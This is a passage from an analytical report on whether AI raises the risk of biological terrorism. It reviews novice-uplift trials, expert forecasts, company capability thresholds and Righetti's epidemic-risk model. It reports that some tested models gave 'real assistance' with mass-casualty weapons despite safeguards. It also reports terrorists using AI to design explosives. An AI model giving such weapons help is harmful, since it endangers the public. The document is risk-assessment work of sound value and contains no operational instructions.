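Part of the disagreement is about what an attacker would have to make. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) was written for SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. It argues that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is thinking of a complete weapon, which has to be produced, stored and delivered. Both could be right, in which case inexperience would be a better safeguard against a catastrophe than against a small attack.

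### What novices managed with AI's help

Researchers can test part of this by giving novices a task and letting only some of them use AI. The difference in success is called uplift, the gain over existing tools such as the internet. Three such studies are *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026); *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025); and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

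| Study | Participants | Work | Result with AI | Result with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | A three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | The baseline |

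In the largest laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025 the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

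Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

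So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its headline result therefore doesn't rule out that AI helps, but it does make a very large effect unlikely for novices using the models of that summer.

Forecasters had expected far more people to succeed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the trial's results came out. According to Hong and colleagues, they forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, which were five times and nearly twice the actual rates. Specialists in the Lugar survey likewise gave high estimates for events that did not happen. But the forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's range of uncertainty. They underestimated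 how hard the work was, but the trial can't show that they were wrong about how much AI helps.

One possible reason for the poor results is that the participants lacked practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to watch than to read about. Another possible reason is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' chats, found that the advice was frequently wrong and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers caused most of the failures, a trial with those models could produce much better results, but if inexperience did, better answers would help less.

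One result of the trial suggests that tacit knowledge is a smaller barrier for some laboratory tasks than for others. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, since people usually learn it from a colleague, but more than half the internet-only group managed it. Still, about 94% of all participants did not finish the core tasks, even with a laboratory, the materials and plenty of time.

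The trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate tasks into one process, turn anything into a weapon or hide what they were doing, all of which a real plotter would have to do. But a real plotter could keep trying for years, while the participants had eight weeks of half-days.

In a pilot study, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, a common procedure using bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who didn't have ChatGPT. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the ChatGPT group by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the study doesn't show what novices can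 do alone. The published results list three successes in all for the internet group after the second attempt, but the description adds up to two.

The researchers' observations are more useful than their counts. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version in the final study no longer did this, but its answers were often long enough to slow people down.

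Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87 times the accuracy of people who had only the internet. Their participants worked on a computer, answering questions and solving design problems that took up to 13 hours, and did no laboratory work. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. But both groups scored low on a test of virology troubleshooting, where the novices got 28% and the experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, so many of the novices were probably using them poorly.

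*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from such studies that AI so far helps mainly with digital work and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. It warns against comparing the figures directly, since the studies measured different things. But the gap between a fourfold gain on a computer and an uncertain 1.4-fold gain in a laboratory is what one would expect if knowledge were only part of the problem.

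A more recent trial adds little evidence. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection describes giving a small number of novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either its own new model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group to measure uplift against. The company acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It has begun trials that include laboratory work.

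No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, and these three studies tested only novices. People with some training may gain more, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI systems that work through a task on their own can now do some biological design work for beginners and let experts try far more designs. Chan and colleagues also describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model. If such robots become common, manual skill will matter less, and trials of novices working by hand will be a poorer measure of the danger.

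### What terrorists have done with AI

Terrorists already use AI for ordinary weapons. Bergen cites a study in which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that Islamic State members had come to train them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

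This is some of the most direct evidence of how terrorists behave when they get access to AI, although it comes from a single group. It fits the view of Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, whom Bergen also quotes, that terrorists are seldom technological pioneers but "are often capable adopters". The group used AI to improve its bombs, which also fits the argument that terrorists prefer what works. But nobody can now assume that such groups will be slow to adopt AI.

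The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers called "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. So safeguards do not reliably stop models from answering. But as with Brent and McKelvey's conversations, nobody tried to act on the answers, so the test does not show whether they would help someone carry out an attack.

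### Whether to trust the industry's warnings

Bergen accepts that the fears of the Bush years were hype but takes the new ones seriously, partly because terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets and found that more than half had been to university and that all the masterminds had degrees. But these men were educated long before chatbots existed, and they attacked with bombs and aircraft. Education did not lead earlier groups to weapons of mass destruction, though it may help a group use AI.

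His other reason is that the warnings now come from leaders of the AI industry, not politicians. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because Sunak was a politician and many of the earlier warnings came from technical experts. Theodore Taylor and Richard Garwin, for example, had worked on nuclear weapons, and their forecasts failed.

AI developers' interests can also bias their warnings. A company that warns of its product's dangerous abilities also advertises how capable it is, and may encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But such warnings also invite regulation and lawsuits, so the direction of the bias is unclear and may change with the occasion. In April 2026 several biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them alarming advice. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reported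 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. A few months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI might give malicious people an easy way to kill millions. His warning is compatible with Anthropic's reply, because he was describing more powerful future systems, but each statement suited the company at the time.

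OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a new British laboratory meant to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. That commitment is better evidence than speeches that the companies are sincere about the risk. But the laboratory will also use AI to speed up medical research, which could benefit the companies, so the amount doesn't reflect only their fear of terrorism.

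In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. There is published evidence for this. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in 2025 that researchers from SecureBio, MIT and elsewhere had found that an OpenAI model scored 43.8% on such questions, while virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialties. But the claim is only about answering questions. The executives have no special knowledge of how many terrorists want a biological weapon or what those terrorists could do in a laboratory, and the earlier forecasters were wrong about both.

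### Knowledge without intent

Low ability and low intent seem to explain most of why no catastrophe has happened, and AI mainly affects ability. That could matter a great deal even if AI makes nobody more violent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei's argument that AI could give expert help to people who have the motive but only average ability. Until now, very few people have had both the motive and the expertise.

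To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a country of 300 million, one person in a million wants to kill on a vast scale and one in a million has the necessary skill. Each group would have 300 people, but if the two traits are unrelated, almost certainly nobody would be in both. If AI gave the skill to one person in a hundred, about three people would have both traits, even though the number who wanted to kill had not changed. They would still need materials, a laboratory and time to work unnoticed.

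Drawing on interviews with people who have worked in biosecurity laboratories for decades, Olvera argues in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that AI gives most attackers no new reason to choose biological weapons. These weapons are hard to time and aim, and AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. Boko Haram's use of AI supports her argument. The argument is weaker for the few groups that wanted indiscriminate death, such as Aum and the Chicago group RISE. They lacked the ability to cause it, and a similar group today could benefit most from AI.

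AI could also make plots harder for police to stop. A plotter who can consult a chatbot needs fewer accomplices, and police often learn of plots through accomplices. But he may leave a record of his questions with the company that runs the chatbot, unless he runs the model on his own computer.

The effect of spreading skill more widely depends partly on how many people already have it. Olvera reports two rough estimates of the number of Americans who could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, assuming that only a third of those with the technical skill would work out the method on their own. Michael Montague, another specialist, estimated 40 to 70, assuming that very few people have the necessary knowledge, the equipment and long unsupervised access to a laboratory. If AI supplied all the missing knowledge, Sharkey's figure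 would roughly triple and Montague's would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700.

The two estimates also lead to different conclusions from the rarity of past attacks. If thousands of people have had the ability for years and at most one or two have used it to kill, then people with the ability almost never want to, and tripling their number would be worrying mainly if the newcomers were less stable or less closely watched than professional scientists. If only a few dozen people had the ability, the rarity of attacks tells us little about what a much larger group would do.

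## How to apply the record to AI capability results

Sharkey and Montague estimated how many people could misuse a virus, not how likely anyone is to do it. AI developers' dangerous capability evaluations have a similar limit. They test whether a model can do, or help a person do, tasks that could cause severe harm. In biology, developers ask models difficult laboratory questions, have experts grade attack plans that people wrote with a model's help, and compare novices who have a model with novices who don't. A high score shows what a model can do under test conditions, but not how many people want to start an epidemic.

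### From a test score to a risk

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out what is missing. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

An evaluation mostly bears on the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Suppose AI doubles this chance from 1% to 2%. If there is one serious attempt every ten years, successful attacks go from an average of one every 1,000 years to one every 500. If there are ten attempts a year, they go from one every ten years to one every five. The evaluation result is the same in both cases, but successful attacks are a hundred times more frequent in the second.

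AI developers' thresholds mostly concern ability. OpenAI's "High" level in biology covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to this level, and in July of that year it began treating new models as "High", at first as a precaution. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but that it had not crossed CB-2. None of these findings is a forecast of how often attacks will happen, so the failed forecasts of the 2000s don't contradict them.

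A threshold can also be based on harm. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The researchers could put illustrative figures into their formula for cyberattacks, but they thought the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical threshold.

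### Righetti's estimate without AI

Righetti had already attempted a biological estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), written for GovAI, an AI policy research group. He limited it to attacks in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a contagious virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State. It also excludes the anthrax letters, because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person.

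His model has six parameters. The table shows the four that differ between groups of people, with 90% intervals in brackets for the three that are hardest to estimate. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The two rows of products come from multiplying his central values.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who could afford an attempt | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
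| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Could also overcome obstacles outside it | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Product: capable people | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Product: yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

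Righetti estimated the number of people by scaling American figures for degrees and wealth up to the whole world. This is one of his firmer estimates because good data exist.

**Laboratory success.** He had little evidence here except opinion, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help. He also assumed, based on past terrorist plots and a survey, that 32% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The median survey respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year, so most of the expected successes come from the few who don't give up.

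**Success outside the laboratory.** An attacker also has to obtain materials and avoid the police. Righetti compared this with several kinds of past crime. The University of Maryland's database has 48 cases of lone individuals seeking a biological weapon, and in 10 of them the person obtained one. Two of 32 plots against American presidents injured the target, and 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies succeeded. He raised his estimate above the general success rate because anyone who had already made a virus would be unusually capable. He gives his estimate for people without a biology PhD as 26%, 33% and 50% in different places, and the table uses 26%.

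**Willingness.** Righetti found about two cases in thirty years in which STEM graduates might have chosen a contagious weapon if they could have made one. From these he estimated 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Plots against presidents gave him 0.1 per million, and his figure of 0.03 lies between the two. The estimate from presidential plots looks too high. He divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but the American population since 1945 adds up to nearly 20 billion person-years, which would give about 0.002 per million.

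**Spread.** He gave an attack a 20% chance (10–40%) of becoming an epidemic. That is roughly a 40% chance that a known virus would be suitable, times a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, times an 80% chance that it spreads. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

**Deaths.** Natural epidemics suggested about 2.5 million deaths if an attack did take off, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

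Adding up the three groups gives a 0.77% chance of an attack each year. A fifth of that is 0.15%, which matches Righetti's published figure for the yearly risk of an epidemic. His 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. His simulations give a median of 2,000 expected deaths a year, with an interval from 146 to 35,000.

Biology PhDs are a fifth of the capable people but account for about three-quarters of this risk, because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to try. The one well-known case behind that assumption is that of Bruce Ivins, whose guilt was never established in court.

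### What AI changes in the model

Righetti then supposed that AI passes two tests: it lets an additional 10% of STEM graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory during a three-month trial, and it helps them write an attack plan that expert judges consider satisfactory. If developers added no safeguards, he estimated, the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0% (interval 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths would rise to 14,000 a year (interval 1,200 to 305,000). If AI could also help find more dangerous viruses, the risk would rise only slightly more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach about 50,000 a year because the epidemics would be worse.

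Only part of the sevenfold rise follows directly from the laboratory result. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the success rate of people with a biology PhD, and that it would raise other people's success rate to 1% and make them twice as willing to try. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. Its last figure is slightly above his published 1.05% because it comes from multiplying central values rather than from simulations.

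| Change | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Laboratory success of STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biology PhDs and other people also become more successful | 0.68% |
| People without a biology PhD also become twice as willing to try | 1.1% |

A trial could therefore support a threefold rise, and the rest depends on judgment. More people would plausibly try if success became easier, but there is little evidence of how many. Righetti himself notes that Covid, which showed the world how much harm a virus can do, did not seem to make al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

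The published evidence also doesn't show that AI has reached Righetti's laboratory threshold. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI finished the core tasks slightly less often than those without it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, which excludes a ten-point gain. But the tasks were not identical to Righetti's, the trial was shorter, and the models were from mid-2025. The 1.0% forecast is conditional on AI helping novices more than it did in this trial.

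Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. They included Gary Ackerman, whose work with Jacome and Binder appears throughout the debate on CBRN terrorism. The reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% without AI (0.01–1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1–3.3%), and their estimates of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The specialists also thought AI would raise the number of capable people to about 350,000, compared with Righetti's 981,000.

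This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning. Still, they were free to reject both, and they disagreed with one another so much that some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

### What a larger group of experts expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute paper by Bridget Williams and colleagues, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

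In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median respondent didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025.

The median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the same institute later in 2025, although o3 had already passed the test. The event was also slightly broader, since an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage counted too. Perhaps the test seemed less alarming once a model had passed it, or the new respondents were less worried. They may also have been allowing for safeguards. In the earlier survey, the median expert gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but only 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts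 to get round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

The forecasters also adjusted their estimates to laboratory results. After learning how badly the novices in Hong's trial had done, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They therefore expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to increase the risk to only slightly more than double. In Righetti's model the link is stronger, and the laboratory result alone triples the risk.

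### What 25 clean years say about these numbers

The newer estimates are much lower than those of the Lugar survey, whose mean estimate of the chance of a major biological attack within ten years implies about 3.9% a year. The next table also includes forecasts from 2022 that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts to yearly rates. These forecasts concern a far worse event, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity, and only 14 of the forecasters were experts.

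| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Chance of 25 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, mean | Terrorist biological attack with numerous deaths | 3.9% | 37% |
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 93% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 96% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | The same | 0.1% | 98% |
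| Experts in 2022, up to 2030 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.18% | 96% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, up to 2030 | The same | 0.04% | 99% |

If Righetti's baseline is right, the chance of a quarter-century without an epidemic of the kind he describes was 96%. If the true risk were ten times lower, the chance would have been 99.6%. The record is only 1.03 times as probable under the lower figure, which is almost no reason to prefer it. The formula that reduced the Lugar panel's nuclear estimate by a factor of 1.7 would reduce Righetti's baseline by a factor of 1.04.

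His 1.0% estimate is even harder to test because it applies to a world with much more capable AI, so the years before such AI existed can't count against it.

A human-caused epidemic may already have happened. Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so Covid would qualify if it escaped from a laboratory. But an accident would be no evidence about how often people attack on purpose.

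### A heavy discount or none

A skeptic can treat the new estimates as the latest in a long series of expert warnings, because they come from specialists in a small field and depend on judgment at the crucial steps. Earlier estimates made this way were too high, so the skeptic would divide the final figure by some factor, whatever the details of the model.

The absence of attacks can't supply that factor, because zero attacks divided by any forecast is zero. Forecasts of things that did happen, but less often than expected, are better evidence. The median respondent to Lugar's survey predicted four times as many new nuclear powers within ten years as there were, and forecasters of Hong's trial overestimated the success of novices with AI about fivefold. These two errors suggest dividing by four or five. Dividing by five would lower Righetti's AI estimate from about 1.0% a year to 0.2%, and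 the chance of an epidemic within ten years from 10% to 2%.

Two examples are a weak basis for a general rule, and neither concerns how often attacks happen. Experts in this field have also erred in the opposite direction. Most of those in the Williams survey thought AI was at least five years from matching top virologists, when it was about to do so. Discounting all expert opinion on AI and biology would make that kind of error worse.

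Few people have tried to start an epidemic, and that is still evidence of how many will try next year, however good AI becomes at biology. At the other extreme, someone can argue that the old record is irrelevant because the technology has changed. On this view, terrorists failed for lack of skill, AI may supply the skill, and so the estimate should stay at 1.0%. This is a good reason not to use past failures to predict whether people with AI will succeed, but it doesn't apply to how many will be willing to try.

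Righetti has already used some of this evidence. His estimate of willingness starts from two known cases in thirty years, and his estimate of success outside the laboratory starts from terrorists' and criminals' past results. Lowering his final estimate because attacks have been rare would therefore count the same evidence twice. A skeptic can still object that his estimates of laboratory success and spread rely on expert opinion, which may be biased, but any discount for that bias should apply only to those two estimates.

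### Discounting the right parameter

Discounting Righetti's estimate of unaided laboratory success lowers the estimated risk without AI far more than the estimated risk with AI. Suppose his 1% estimate is five times too high, as the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda might suggest. The rate is then 0.2%, and the risk without AI also falls fivefold. But if a trial finds that AI helps an additional 10% of STEM graduates succeed, their success rate with AI is 10.2% instead of 11%. The difference is small because the trial measures the gain directly.

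The record is more informative about willingness. Righetti assumes that capable STEM graduates make 0.03 attempts per million people per year. If all 20 million STEM graduates were that willing, they would have made 18 attempts in thirty years, nine times the two cases he found. His rate for other people implies 60 attempts over the same period. He cites 13 known cases since 1993 of people pursuing biological agents, about half of them involving STEM graduates. That leaves six or seven for everyone else, about a ninth of what his rate implies. His rate for biology PhDs implies one or two attempts in thirty years, which fits the record, where Ivins may be the only case.

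The table shows the effect of each discount. It uses Righetti's figures for the gains AI adds, except that AI still doubles biology PhDs' starting success rate, whatever that rate is.

| Discount | Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk if AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| Final figure divided by five | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Unaided laboratory success divided by five | 0.03% | 0.9% |
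| Willingness of people without a biology PhD divided by nine | 0.12% | 0.33% |
| Both unaided success and willingness | 0.02% | 0.14% |

Lower willingness among people without biology PhDs barely changes the risk without AI, because most of that risk comes from people with PhDs, but it removes about 70% of the risk with AI, because AI gives the skill mainly to people without that degree. So the rarity of past attempts is a better reason to doubt the AI estimate than the incompetence of past terrorists.

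The case for the full ninefold discount depends on how many attempts went unrecorded. Public sources show about one ricin case every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that they believed the true number was more than ten a year, over thirty times as many. If attempts to make a virus go unnoticed as often, his estimate of willingness needs no discount and may even be too low. But a month of laboratory work is probably harder to hide than an interest in ricin, and people who have tried and failed sometimes talk. The known cases are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of about 0.3% to 1.1% in Righetti's AI scenario, leaving aside any doubts about his other parameters. Police and intelligence services could narrow this range by publishing counts of the plots they have kept secret, even without naming anyone.
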